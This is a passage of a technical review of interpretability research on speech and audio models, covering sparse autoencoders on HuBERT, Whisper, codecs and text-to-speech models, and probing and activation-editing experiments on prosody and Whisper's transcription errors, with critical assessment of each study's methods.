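Laughter and rising pitch both lower the first number, so a negative value doesn't show which occurred. Each direction represents a single property, but both numbers depend on more than one.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, write it as an encoder that gives every feature an activation and a decoder that adds up the directions of the active ones:

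$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. The Top-k rule keeps only the $k$ largest, and many versions also drop negative ones. Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$.

In the example, suppose $k$ is 2, the encoder's rows are the three directions, and there are no constants. Laughter of strength 2 gives the state (−1.2, 1.6), and the three scores are −1.2, 2 and −0.56. Only laughter's score is positive, so only that score is kept, and the decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6), which is the original state.

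If the speaker laughs on an "a" and both properties have strength 2, the state is (0.8, 1.6) and the scores are 0.8, 0.8 and −1.76. The rule picks the right two features, but the decoder returns (0.32, 0.64), 40% of the original, because the two directions point partly against each other and each property lowers the other's score. Training can reduce such errors by adjusting the encoder separately from the directions, but the method works best when few properties are present at once.

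### Features in HuBERT and Whisper

Aparin and colleagues trained an autoencoder for every encoder layer of HuBERT-base and Whisper-small. Each autoencoder had 6,144 features, eight times the 768 numbers in each model's vectors. They used a batch version of the Top-k rule, which keeps an average of 50 features per frame but allows more for a busy frame than a silent one. They trained on just under 2,800 hours of audio, about 45% music, 40% speech and 15% other sounds. The vectors were all unquantised, so the results don't show what information the discrete tokens keep.

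Some features were easy to recognise. One in HuBERT's fourth layer responded to whispering, others responded to laughter, sighs or sneezes, and a pair in the eleventh layer marked the beginning and end of speech. The whispering feature detected whispering with an F1 score of 0.6, which is modest given that both the feature and its threshold were chosen from many for the best result. The team found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds.

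The paper also claims that the features capture semantic information. Its "semantic analysis" consists of classifying spoken vowels and matching features to speech sounds, so this report counts it as evidence about sound. None of the tests measures whether a feature groups "dog" with "puppy". Another test compared features with the brain activity of 19 people listening to audiobooks. About 1% of the Whisper features and 1.5% of the HuBERT features correlated with the signal from one electrode, and many of these responded mainly to particular vowels.

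To match features to speech sounds, Aparin and colleagues labelled a feature with a sound if that sound occurred in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. They then counted a frame as correct if *any* active feature had the right label. Accuracy in the last layer was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT.

The rule is very lenient because it doesn't penalize wrong labels. A frame with active features labelled "s", "k", "m" and "a" counts as correct if the actual sound is any of the four. If four labelled features are active and each is right half the time, independently of the others, at least one is right 94% of the time, so a score of about 0.9 is possible even if no single feature reliably identifies a sound. A classifier that had to choose one sound per frame would be a fairer test.

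### Would a second run find the same features?

Training starts from random weights, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer may learn different features. If they do, a feature is partly a product of the training run, and we learn less about the speech model by naming it. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as a match if the frames where both were active made up more than half of the frames where at least one was. For example, two features that are each active in 100 frames match if they share 80 (80/120, or 0.67) but not if they share 60 (60/140, or 0.43).

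The abstract reports that over 50% of features are consistent across random seeds. The full results for HuBERT are less uniform:

| Test audio | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| Everyday sounds | 447 (7%) | 1,395 (23%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,725 (44%) | 1,826 (30%) |
| Music | 363 (6%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,390 (55%) | 2,267 (37%) |

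In the table, the claim holds only for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10. The percentages may be somewhat too low, since a feature that responds only to guitars can't match anything on a speech test but still counts among the 6,144 features. That is unlikely to explain the 7% at layer 1, where the percentages are similarly low for all three kinds of audio.

For Whisper, the paper compares the fully trained autoencoders only with an earlier stage of the same training run, which is an easier test. Features also differed between the two models. On speech, 50 to 180 HuBERT features had a match in Whisper, depending on the layer. Aparin and colleagues attribute the differences to the models' training data and objectives.

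### How many features hold one sound?

Aparin and colleagues tested whether a single feature held everything about a vowel, in which case removing that feature would make the vowel unrecognisable. They removed features in order of how well each one separated the classes, and trained a new logistic regression classifier after each removal.

Erasing the distinction between five English accents required removing about 2,000 features. The vowel test used recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. Removing 1,152 features, or 19%, almost completely erased the letter "A", while the other vowels stayed recognisable until more than 27% of the features were removed. The researchers conclude that the features are partly disentangled, but note that removing tens of features is enough to erase a concept such as gender or occupation from a text model.

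The comparison with text is rough because the models, concepts and tests all differ. The number for "A" also depends heavily on the classifier. Erasing "A" took 1,152 features when the classifier was logistic regression with no penalty on large weights, but only 160 to 400 with the usual penalty. Aparin and colleagues prefer the stricter, unpenalised test because the penalty may keep a classifier from using information that is still there. They acknowledge, though, that their unpenalised classifiers had more features than training examples and converged poorly. The experiment therefore can't show whether erasing "A" takes hundreds of features or more than a thousand.

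The reverse experiment gave a clearer result, as one or two of the best features were enough to recognise a vowel with high accuracy. One or two of HuBERT's original numbers did just as well, so this didn't require an autoencoder. A vowel can be easy to find but hard to remove, because many other features carry traces of it. A safety tool that switched off only the feature named "A" would therefore leave most of the information about "A" in place.

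### Fewer false detections in Whisper

Whisper sometimes produces a transcript for a recording that contains no speech. Aparin and colleagues looked for features that predict this mistake, using the probability of "no speech" that Whisper computes internally. A recording without speech counts as a false detection if that probability is below 0.5. They trained a classifier to predict false detections from the features, took the 100 features with the largest weights $\beta_j$, and shifted each one against the sign of its weight:

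$$x_{\text{steered}} = W_{\text{dec}}(f + \alpha s) + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad s_j = -\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength, and $s_j$ is zero for all other features. Their simpler baseline was a dense steering vector, the difference between the average hidden states of recordings with and without a false detection. The table's first three columns show the share of false detections in three collections of audio without speech, and the last column shows word errors on clean audiobooks.

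| Version of Whisper | Musan | FSD50K | WHAM | Average | Word errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 5.1 |
| Autoencoder inserted, features unedited | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 5.2 |
| Dense steering vector, α = 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| 100 features edited, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 5.5 |
| 100 features edited, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 98.4 |

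The drop from 0.37 to 0.11 is large, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. About a quarter of it comes from just passing the states through the autoencoder, mostly on WHAM, and Aparin and colleagues say that this effect needs further study. The remaining drop, from 0.30 to 0.11, comes from editing the features. They chose the features using only FSD50K, so the results on the other two collections are good evidence that the edit generalises.

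Tripling the strength removed every false detection but made Whisper get nearly every word wrong. The dense vector had not reached that point at the highest strength tested. A stronger dense vector might have removed more false detections, so the table doesn't prove that the sparse features are the better tool.

### Sparse features in codecs

*AudioSAE* leaves out EnCodec because an autoencoder trained on its encoder's output was not sparse enough. The number of features that were ever active was close to the 128 dimensions of EnCodec's vectors, so the autoencoder had hardly expanded those vectors.

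Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) reported results for EnCodec in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, using about 31 hours of singing, choral music and instruments. They penalised the sum of the activations instead of using the Top-k rule. In their sparsest EnCodec autoencoder, about 95% of the 16,384 features were inactive. That would leave roughly 800 active features for a vector of 128 numbers, which is hard to call sparse because there are about six times as many active features as numbers in the original vector.

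The results for the codec WavTokenizer were much sparser, with 99.3% to 99.9% of features inactive. Paek and colleagues suggest that its tokens may already separate properties well. The sparsity may instead come from WavTokenizer's single codebook. If the autoencoder receives quantised vectors, its inputs all come from a limited list, and it can learn a few features for each entry.

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (March 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues applied the Top-k rule to codecs to study accent. They averaged a codec's codebook vectors over up to 30 seconds of speech, trained an autoencoder on the averages, and used its features to tell American from British speakers. They tested on new speakers. They set the number of active features in proportion to the length of the codec's vectors, so it differs between codecs. The table adds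 their reported changes to the score of a linear classifier on the original vectors. It uses the setting with the fewest active features and ten times as many features in total as the vector has numbers.

| Codec | Active features | Original vector, F1 in % | Sparse features | Only which features are active | Only their strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 7 | 80.2 | 59.8 | 41.3 | 54.6 |
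| DAC | 52 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Mimi | 26 | 88.8 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 64.1 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 68.8 |

For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which imitate self-supervised models, knowing which features are active works nearly as well as knowing their strengths too. The strengths matter more for DAC. For EnCodec, knowing only which features are active is no better than always answering "American", which would score about 41.1%.

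Wang and colleagues define a codec as more interpretable if its sparse features lose less accuracy compared with the original vector. By this measure, DAC usually ranked first for distinguishing American from British speech, although Mimi's sparse features identified the accent more accurately. No one checked whether a person could understand the features, so the measure doesn't show that they are interpretable in that sense. The ranking at this setting also follows the number of active features, which was 52 for the two best codecs and only 7 for EnCodec. But the number of active features can't fully explain the accuracy losses, because EnCodec lost only 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kbps and 16 to 20 at 6 kbps, with the same 7 features.

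In September, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) continued the work in a second paper with the same main title, covering age, gender and accent in five codecs. This time they trained the autoencoders on single frames. For each pair of groups, such as women and men, they found the 30 features that were relatively more frequent in each group than in the other. Wherever one of these features was active, they set it to $+\alpha$ if it belonged to the target group and to $-\alpha$ if it belonged to the source group. They then decoded the audio and used classifiers to assess the voice.

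Gender was the easiest to change. The classifier labeled edited women's voices as male in all five codecs, and male-to-female edits worked strongly in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and Qwen's tokenizer. Old voices became younger in every codec, but young voices became reliably older in only some. Edits in SpeechTokenizer raised the predicted age of young speakers the most, to 52, while edits in EnCodec never raised it above its starting point. Stronger accent edits often had no further effect or even partly reversed the change.

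Editing 30 randomly chosen features in Mimi had less effect, and hardly any on gender, so the choice of features mattered in that codec. Wang and colleagues ran this control only on Mimi. The control matters because the edits generally increased word errors and lowered predicted sound quality, and damage alone can change a classifier's output. For example, DAC without an autoencoder raised the average probability that American speakers sounded American rather than South Asian from 57% to 74%. The team also chose the features using the same recordings they edited, so the study doesn't show how well those features would work for new speakers.

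### Features in models that generate speech tokens

Two studies from June 2026 trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models that produce discrete speech tokens. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) used CosyVoice 3, whose language model receives text and generates 25 speech tokens per second of audio. Their autoencoders had 16,384 features, with about 50 active at a time. For each feature, they found the 20 positions where it was most active. They called it a text feature if at most 20% of these positions were speech tokens, an audio feature if at least 80% were, and a mixed feature otherwise.

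Mixed features are interesting because one that is active for both the written and the spoken word "cold" would link the two forms. They made up 47.3% of features at layer 12 but only 4.1% at layer 20, where 74.3% were audio features. Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine text and speech before the later layers shift to producing sound.

A mixed feature doesn't necessarily link written and spoken words, though. At layer 0, 42.6% of the features were already mixed, but each vector there depends on a single text or speech token, so the model can't have combined the two yet. At layer 23, 83.1% were text features, which the team interprets as a return to the text vocabulary. But the states they collected at that layer came mainly from text positions, which could produce the same figure.

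Their best example of a mixed feature is active for the sound sequence "ohl" in both text and speech, which links the two forms by pronunciation. The examples they describe include phonemes, words, years, laughter, stuttering and accents, but none of them groups words by meaning across text and speech. As in the SemBridge study, the model also receives the words as text, so no feature here can show that the model recovers them from audio.

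In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 4,096 features on the text-to-speech model IndexTTS2, using 56,000 generated recordings that combined 400 texts, seven emotions and 20 voices. To find features for an emotion, they compared how many sentences activated each feature when spoken with that emotion and when spoken neutrally. The text and voice were the same in both versions, so the words can't explain the difference. They found that emotion is spread over several features, and that editing a small set of them changes the emotion of the generated speech.

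No published study appears to have trained a sparse autoencoder on a model that takes in the user's speech as tokens, such as Moshi or MiMo-V2.6. A feature shared by "dog" and "puppy" would be most informative in such a model.

### Why features are hard to name by ear

In a text model, a person or another language model can name a feature by reading passages where the words that activate it are marked. In a speech model, a single audio frame is too short to mean much to a listener. A longer clip is easier to hear but contains many other sounds, so the listener has to guess which sound activated the feature.

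To name a feature, Aparin and colleagues joined active frames from different recordings into two-second clips, ran the clips through an audio captioning model, and used GPT-4o mini to combine the captions. This worked for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitars. But a feature that was active on the sound "ba" was named "a man is speaking", which is true but would fit many other features equally well. This may be because the captioning model was trained mainly on music and everyday sounds. The clips may also have contributed, since a string of isolated vowels from many people can resemble several people talking.

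Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, named features in the language model of Qwen2-Audio, which takes in continuous vectors. They trained the autoencoders on about 118,000 clips of everyday sounds and emotional speech. To choose clips that represent a feature, they multiplied its average activation $\mu$ by the share of positions $c$ where it is active:

$$r = \mu \cdot c.$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 at one of ten positions in one clip and 2 at five of ten positions in another. Its average activation is 1 in both clips, but the scores are 0.1 and 0.5, so the second clip ranks higher. Because the score favours clips in which a feature stays active, it suits rain or an engine but is a poor fit for consonants and other brief events in speech.

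They kept the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike, used one model to caption four clips for each feature, and used another to summarise what the captions had in common. Experts then listened to representative clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names produced the same way for the model's original numbers. This is the best human check of feature names among these studies, but the experts heard the same kind of clips that the names were based on. A name can describe a feature's top clips perfectly even if the feature is also active for quite different sounds.

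Their automatic check is weaker because it uses CLAP, a model that places sounds and descriptions in one vector space, both to select the features and to score their names. By that score, names from deeper layers matched a list of sound labels better, with an F1 of 0.49 at layer 5 and 0.60 at layer 26. This trend is uncertain because the coherence scores printed beside the three layers are identical to those another table gives for three sizes of autoencoder at layer 26, so the rows may be mislabeled.

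Koriagin and colleagues tested whether a feature's name fits examples beyond its strongest activations. Gemini named each feature from its five strongest activations, then rated how well the name fitted the feature's weaker activations and examples from other features, mixed together. If the name is good, the feature's own examples should get higher ratings. Text features got a ranking score of 0.921, audio features 0.653 and mixed features 0.558, where chance is 0.5.

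The low score for audio could mean that the names are wrong, or that Gemini can't detect what they describe in a one-second clip (25 speech tokens). The team points out that using the same model for both jobs could also raise the scores, because it may repeat its own mistakes. Mixed features should be good evidence of a link between speech and text, but their score of 0.558 is too low to trust most of their names without further checks.

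Instead of naming features, Paek and colleagues measured the pitch, loudness and brightness of the audio and trained linear probes to predict these properties from the sparse features. The probes chose the right pitch out of 66 between 75% and 87% of the time, and the right brightness level out of 20 at most 46% of the time. The probes' weights show which features go with which pitch. But this method finds only the properties that someone thought to measure, a limit that sparse autoencoders were meant to remove.

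### Sparse features against linear probes

Because the Top-k rule is not linear, an autoencoder can make some of the information in a hidden state easier for a linear probe to use, though it can't add any. In the earlier codebook example, no straight line separated vowels from consonants. An autoencoder with one feature for each vector would let a linear probe separate them, just as one-hot vectors did.

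Tests of whether this helps in practice have been discouraging for text models. Aparin and colleagues cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse features had no advantage over ordinary linear probes in several classification tasks.

The speech results are similar. In the March codec study, sparse features mostly did worse than the original vectors at identifying accents. The gap shrank as more features were active, and SpeechTokenizer was the only codec whose sparse features sometimes did slightly better. In *AudioSAE*, classifiers trained on vectors rebuilt from the features did about as well as those trained on the original vectors, and sometimes better on emotion. Paek and colleagues report no probe on the original codec vectors, so we can't tell from their results whether the autoencoder helped.

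Aparin and colleagues also list studies in which sparse features were useful for text, including choosing training data, detecting machine-written text and explaining why some fine-tuned models become broadly misaligned. These studies used the features for other purposes, so they don't overturn the result on classification. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) addresses a different criticism, that sparse autoencoders steer text models poorly. It found that steering works much better when labelled datasets, instead of a language model, determine what each feature stands for, but prompting the model still worked better. Labels from datasets could matter even more for audio, where automatic names are less reliable.

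The strongest case for sparse features is that they can reveal what a classifier relies on. In an example that Aparin and colleagues cite, Bricken and colleagues trained a linear classifier on sparse features to detect prompts about biological weapons. One feature responded to academic formatting, and the classifier treated it as a sign that a prompt was harmless. Academic formatting could therefore help a harmful prompt pass as harmless. An accuracy score would not have exposed this shortcut. Similarly, a classifier that recognises spoken requests only by the word "please" could score highly, and a list of its most heavily weighted features might reveal the shortcut. This would work only if the feature for "please" were labelled correctly, and not as "a man is speaking".

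## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, tested whether Whisper's hidden states reveal that a recording contains no speech. They collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 without speech, concentrating on non-speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed as words. They then trained linear probes on Whisper's decoder, the half of the model that writes the text. At layers 10 to 28, the probes told the two groups apart every time, so the decoder's states revealed the absence of speech even when Whisper transcribed a recording as words.

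The probes read the state at the last token, after Whisper had finished the transcript, so the information may have come too late to affect it. The probes may also have partly recognised the kind of sentence that Whisper invents. A probe shows only that information can be decoded. To find out whether the information affects the output, researchers have to change the hidden state and check whether the output changes.

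### Three ways to change a hidden state

Suppose an audio model hears "He is on the lilo" (an inflatable mattress) twice from the same speaker, once as a statement and once as a question. A written prompt then asks which it was, in one word. The hidden state at the last position of the prompt leads to the answer, and the model's preference can be written as log-odds:

$$m = \ln\frac{p(\text{question})}{p(\text{statement})}.$$

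At 0 the two answers are equally likely. At −2, "question" has about 12% of their combined probability.

**Activation patching** copies a hidden state from the model's run on one recording into its run on the other. The researcher runs the model on the question and saves the hidden state at the last position of one layer. The researcher then runs the model on the statement, replaces the last-position state at the same layer with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. If the log-odds rise, something in the copied state affects the answer. Copying from the statement to the question should lower them.

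**Ablation** needs only one recording. The researcher runs the model on the question but sets one component's output to zero. If the model stops answering "question", it may have needed that component, or the zero may have been so unusual a value that it disrupted the rest of the computation.

**Direction injection** uses averages over many recordings. With $\mu_q$ as the average state for questions and $\mu_s$ for statements, the researcher adds a multiple of the difference to the state:

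$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(\mu_q - \mu_s).$$

A small invented model shows what can go wrong. Its state has two numbers. The first is always −2, because the model leans towards "statement". The second is 1 for questions and −1 for statements. The later layers add the first number to half the second. The difference between the averages is (0, 2), so each unit of $\alpha$ raises the log-odds by 1:

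| Strength α | Log-odds for the question | Log-odds for the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A probe can read the second number perfectly, and that number affects the log-odds, but the unedited model answers "statement" for both recordings. With an edit of strength 2, the model gets both right. At strength 3, it calls both recordings questions, but its accuracy on questions alone stays the same. Adding 2 to the log-odds of every recording would also have corrected both answers, without changing the hidden state.

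### Not perceived, misread or underused

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used such edits to study why audio models give wrong answers about prosody. They distinguish three failures. The audio encoder may lose the difference between the recordings, so that it never reaches the language model. The language model may receive the difference but represent the wrong category. Or it may represent the right category but use it too little in the answer.

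The tests covered Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which all take continuous vectors as input. The intonation test used 430 recordings from the IViE collection, in which 72 speakers read three sentences as statements and as questions. In two larger collections, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak the same words in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices. DeSTA2.5-Audio had been trained on CREMA-D, so that pairing was excluded, which left eleven combinations of model and collection.

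Linear probes on the vectors that enter the language model tested for the first failure, using speakers the probes had not been trained on. They classified intonation correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 51% to 58% for encoders with random weights. The probes also identified emotion well in the three models with Whisper-style encoders, but not in Phi-4. On CREMA-D, accuracy for Phi-4 was 84% in the middle of the encoder but only 54% where the vectors enter the language model, lower than with random weights.

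For the second failure, Peng and Nuchged applied the logit lens at the answer position and compared the scores of words such as "question" and "asking" with those of words such as "statement" and "fact". In eight of the eleven cases, this comparison ranked the recordings well at some late layer, with results from 0.81 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance.

The third test compares what the model answers in three conditions: with only a transcript, with the audio, and with a transcript that states the answer, such as "The speaker says (asking a question)". The transcript alone measures how far the words and the model's habits go. The stated cue gives a practical upper limit. The share of the range between them that the audio recovers is

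$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{audio} - \text{transcript}}{\text{transcript with cue} - \text{transcript}}.$$

On ESD, a further collection of emotional speech, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.207 with the transcript, 0.680 with the audio and 0.991 with the cue. (The score is the share of each emotion's recordings that the model names correctly, averaged over the four emotions.) The audio added 0.473 out of a possible 0.784, or 60%. The results for the eleven main cases were:

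| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underused | 48%, underused | 24%, partly misread |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 31%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underused | 92%, close to the limit | 43%, underused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underused | Excluded | 59%, underused |

In seven of the eleven cases, the category was readable but the model used it only partly or not at all when answering. DeSTA2.5 answered "statement" to every recording in the intonation test unless the cue was written out. This agrees with Billa's finding that audio models retain the tone of voice but mostly fail to use it.

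The "not perceived" label doesn't quite fit Phi-4 on CREMA-D. A linear probe on a late state of its language model recovered 0.93 of a possible 2 bits about the emotion. The language model can't create information about a recording, so a good deal of the information about emotion must have reached the language model. The earlier probe probably missed this information by averaging the frames.

### How readable was the intonation?

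The evidence for intonation is weaker than the ranking scores suggest. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 3 those scores were 0.81 to 0.83, but linear probes on the same states supplied only 0.32, 0.41 and 0.23 of the one bit available. Audio Flamingo's margin of error was 0.28, so its true value could be zero. (DeSTA2.5's states separated questions from statements perfectly and supplied the whole bit.)

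These figures conflict less than they seem to. A probe that is equally confident about every recording and provides 0.32 bits of information would be right 82% of the time. The two measures also come from different methods, since the lens uses the model's own output layer while the probe had to learn from about 340 recordings. Peng and Nuchged base their conclusion on the lens and advise treating intonation as less readable than emotion.

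The recordings also have a flaw. Two of the three sentence pairs differ only in intonation, but the third, "We live in Ealing" and "You live in Ealing?", also differs in its pronoun. A classifier that used only the pronoun would identify about a third of the recordings with certainty and guess the rest. It would supply 0.33 bits and get a ranking score of 0.78, close to what the models achieved. Its accuracy would be 67%, so the 71% to 81% at the input to the language model suggests that some information about intonation reaches it, though the margin is small for Audio Flamingo 3, at 71%. Scoring just the two pairs that differ only in intonation would show how much of the late-layer result depends on the pronoun.

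The recovery figures are more reliable in this respect, because the transcript also contains the pronoun. But for intonation they count only the questions, so a model that answered "question" more often when given any audio would also appear to recover part of the range.

### What the edits changed

Peng and Nuchged next edited the state at the answer position, in the layer where the lens ranked the recordings best. They split emotion into two contrasts, happy against sad and neutral against angry, which gives eighteen cases. Patching moved the log-odds in the expected direction every time, by similar amounts both ways:

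| Model | Towards "question" | Towards "statement" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +1.15 | −1.15 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | +1.69 | −1.80 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | +1.59 | −1.64 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | +7.15 | −7.60 |

On VESUS, the shifts ranged from about 0.4 in Phi-4 to 5.2 in the strongest cases, and on CREMA-D they reached 8.75. The same patch at the first layer had almost no effect, so not every swap of states moves the answer. However, this control is easy to pass because the answer position contains little information from the audio at that layer.

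DeSTA2.5 gives the most revealing result, a log-odds shift of 7.15, which multiplies the odds of "question" by more than 1,000. This late in the network, the state at the answer position largely determines the answer, so the model's own log-odds probably differ by several units between questions and statements. They could be −3 for questions and −10 for statements, for example, and both would lead to "statement", as in the invented model above. The intonation seems to affect the log-odds, but not enough to overcome the model's preference for "statement".

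Direction injection raised the log-odds in all eighteen cases, by 0.29 to 3.20 per unit of $\alpha$. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of questions the model recognised rose from 14% without the edit to 74%, 95% and 100% at strengths of 1, 2 and 3. This share, or the equivalent for emotion, reached 100% in fifteen cases, but for DeSTA2.5 on intonation it stayed at zero even at a strength of 8. A patch between matched recordings moves the state, on average, by the same vector as an injection of strength 1, so the two edits should have similar effects. They do in Qwen2.5-Omni (1.15 and 1.34), but they differ greatly in DeSTA2.5, and it is unclear why.

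These recoveries provide little evidence about whether the models could judge prosody better. The injected vector is the same for every recording, so it carries no information about which ones are questions. Any edit that raises the log-odds of "question" will turn every answer into "question" if it is strong enough. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge that the effect is a bias towards one class rather than a selective return of the correct judgement. At the strengths needed for full recovery, the models also answered "question" for some statements.

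A better edit would enlarge the difference already present in each state. In the invented model, multiplying the second number by five gives log-odds of 0.5 for the question and −4.5 for the statement, so the model classifies both correctly, and the statement by a wider margin than before.

The last experiment repeated the injection with sparse autoencoders. Between 33 and 102 features, at most 0.5% of the total, accounted for 95% of the estimated influence on the answer. Shifting only these features raised recognition of the target class to at least 99% in seventeen of the eighteen cases. In the other case, Phi-4's recognition of angry voices in VESUS rose from 9% to 78%. Passing a state through the autoencoder may change the answers by itself, as it did when *AudioSAE* steered Whisper. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 35% of questions without the autoencoder and 63% with the autoencoder in place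 but no features shifted, although the two figures come from different test recordings.

Some emotion features correlated closely with loudness, at up to 0.73. The intonation features correlated with pitch slope at only about 0.3, and in Audio Flamingo 3 they correlated more with the length of the recording than with its pitch. The edits therefore show that a few features can control the answer, but not that those features represent a rising pitch.

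### Repeated words and "white lice"

Glazer and colleagues used patching and ablation to explain transcription errors. Whisper sometimes gets stuck in a loop and transcribes ten spoken repetitions of "hey" as hundreds. The researchers took 102 Japanese and English recordings that tend to cause such loops. At each of the decoder's 32 layers, they replaced one component's output with its output for a clean recording (patching) or set it to zero (ablation).

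Only patching cross-attention, the component through which the decoder uses the audio, stopped the loops. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of them, and layer 18 accounted for a further 13%. Targeting just one of the decoder's 640 attention heads, in layer 18, reduced repetition by 78.1%. Editing the decoder's attention to its own text had no measurable effect. Glazer and colleagues suggest that a loop starts when the decoder stops tracking its position in the audio, and that its attention to its own text then keeps the loop going.

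This is good evidence that Whisper's loops depend on a few components. The percentages may be too high for new recordings if the same 102 recordings were used both to choose the best head and to score it. The paper also proposes editing these components to prevent loops without harming ordinary transcription. Checking for harm would need a separate test on recordings that Whisper already transcribes correctly.

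The second experiment concerns meaning more directly. The team synthesised 700 sentences in which the speaker says an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". For each sentence that the model got wrong by writing the expected word, they mixed the model's activations at one component with those for white noise:

$$\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{speech}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}.$$

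| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 700 sentences | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by an edit in the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected by an edit in the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

Adding noise to the encoder often restored the word "lice". If the encoder handled only sound and the decoder handled context, as researchers usually assume, the noise should have made the word harder to recognize. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder also represents which words are likely to occur together.

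That is plausible, but the percentages are hard to interpret. An error seems to count as corrected if an edit to any one of many components works, which gives each sentence many chances. "Lice" and "rice" are also nearly tied before any edit, so almost any disturbance could change which word the models choose. Applying the same edits to the sentences that the models got right would show how often noise turns "lice" into "rice". The models may also expect "rice" after "white" only because the two words often occur together.

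Glazer and colleagues also trained probes to tell which of two categories, such as fruits and clothing, a spoken word belongs to. Average accuracy was 85.6% in the last layer of Whisper's encoder. Countries were the easiest category, averaging 91.2%, but their names often share endings such as "-ia" and "-land", so the probe may depend on sound here too. Unlike the "white lice" experiment, this one involved no edit, so it can't show whether Whisper uses the categories.

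### What a test on discrete tokens would need

None of these models takes discrete speech tokens as input. Whisper works from a spectrogram, and the other models pass unrounded vectors to the language model. Peng and Nuchged excluded speech-to-speech models such as Moshi and left open whether their findings apply to those models.

The first step with a token model would be to check that the tokenizer preserves the difference, since most HuBERT tokens stayed the same when Onda and colleagues raised the pitch of a word. If the difference is lost, injecting a "question" direction might still change the model's answer, but the edit would be adding information that the tokens lack.

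Tokens also allow an experiment that is harder with continuous vectors. Researchers could swap the tokens of the last word between the two recordings, one codebook at a time, before passing them to the language model. If swapping the tokens from Mimi's second to eighth codebooks changed Moshi's reply and swapping those from the first did not, Moshi would be getting the intonation from the later codebooks. Researchers would first need to align the recordings, since a drawn-out final word takes up more frames.

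Moshi also has no fixed answer position, because it listens and speaks at the same time. The test would have to define an outcome in the conversation, such as whether Moshi replies to "He is on the lilo" as if it were a question. The score should count questions and statements equally, so that a general tendency to answer doesn't look like an improvement.

Finally, the edit should change the reply only where it ought to. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), a study of text models, sets a test for this in advance. A patch that carries a constraint must shift the log-odds by more than 1 when the constraint applies, and by no more than 1 when the researchers have removed it from the prompt. For intonation, copying a state from one statement into another should not change the model's reply.

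No 2026 study appears to have run this test on a model that reads a user's speech as tokens. The closest work on intonation is on models that generate speech. In the text-to-speech systems CSM and Fish Audio S2, a large language model computes a hidden state for each frame, and a smaller network turns that state into most of the frame's tokens. Vigneaux and Cole gave the smaller network the state from the other version of the sentence and kept the first token unchanged. This moved the melody by 0.98 in CSM and 0.91 in S2, on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. Exchanging only the first token moved it by 0.01 in CSM and 0.11 in S2, so the hidden state determines almost all of the melody.

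Steering that state by adding the difference between the average states moved the melody by 0.74 in CSM and 0.76 in S2. Adding the direction that a linear probe uses moved it by only 0.05 and 0.14, even at the most effective strength. A linear probe is trained to find a direction that reliably separates the examples, but the later parts of the model may hardly respond to that direction, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which edit will work.

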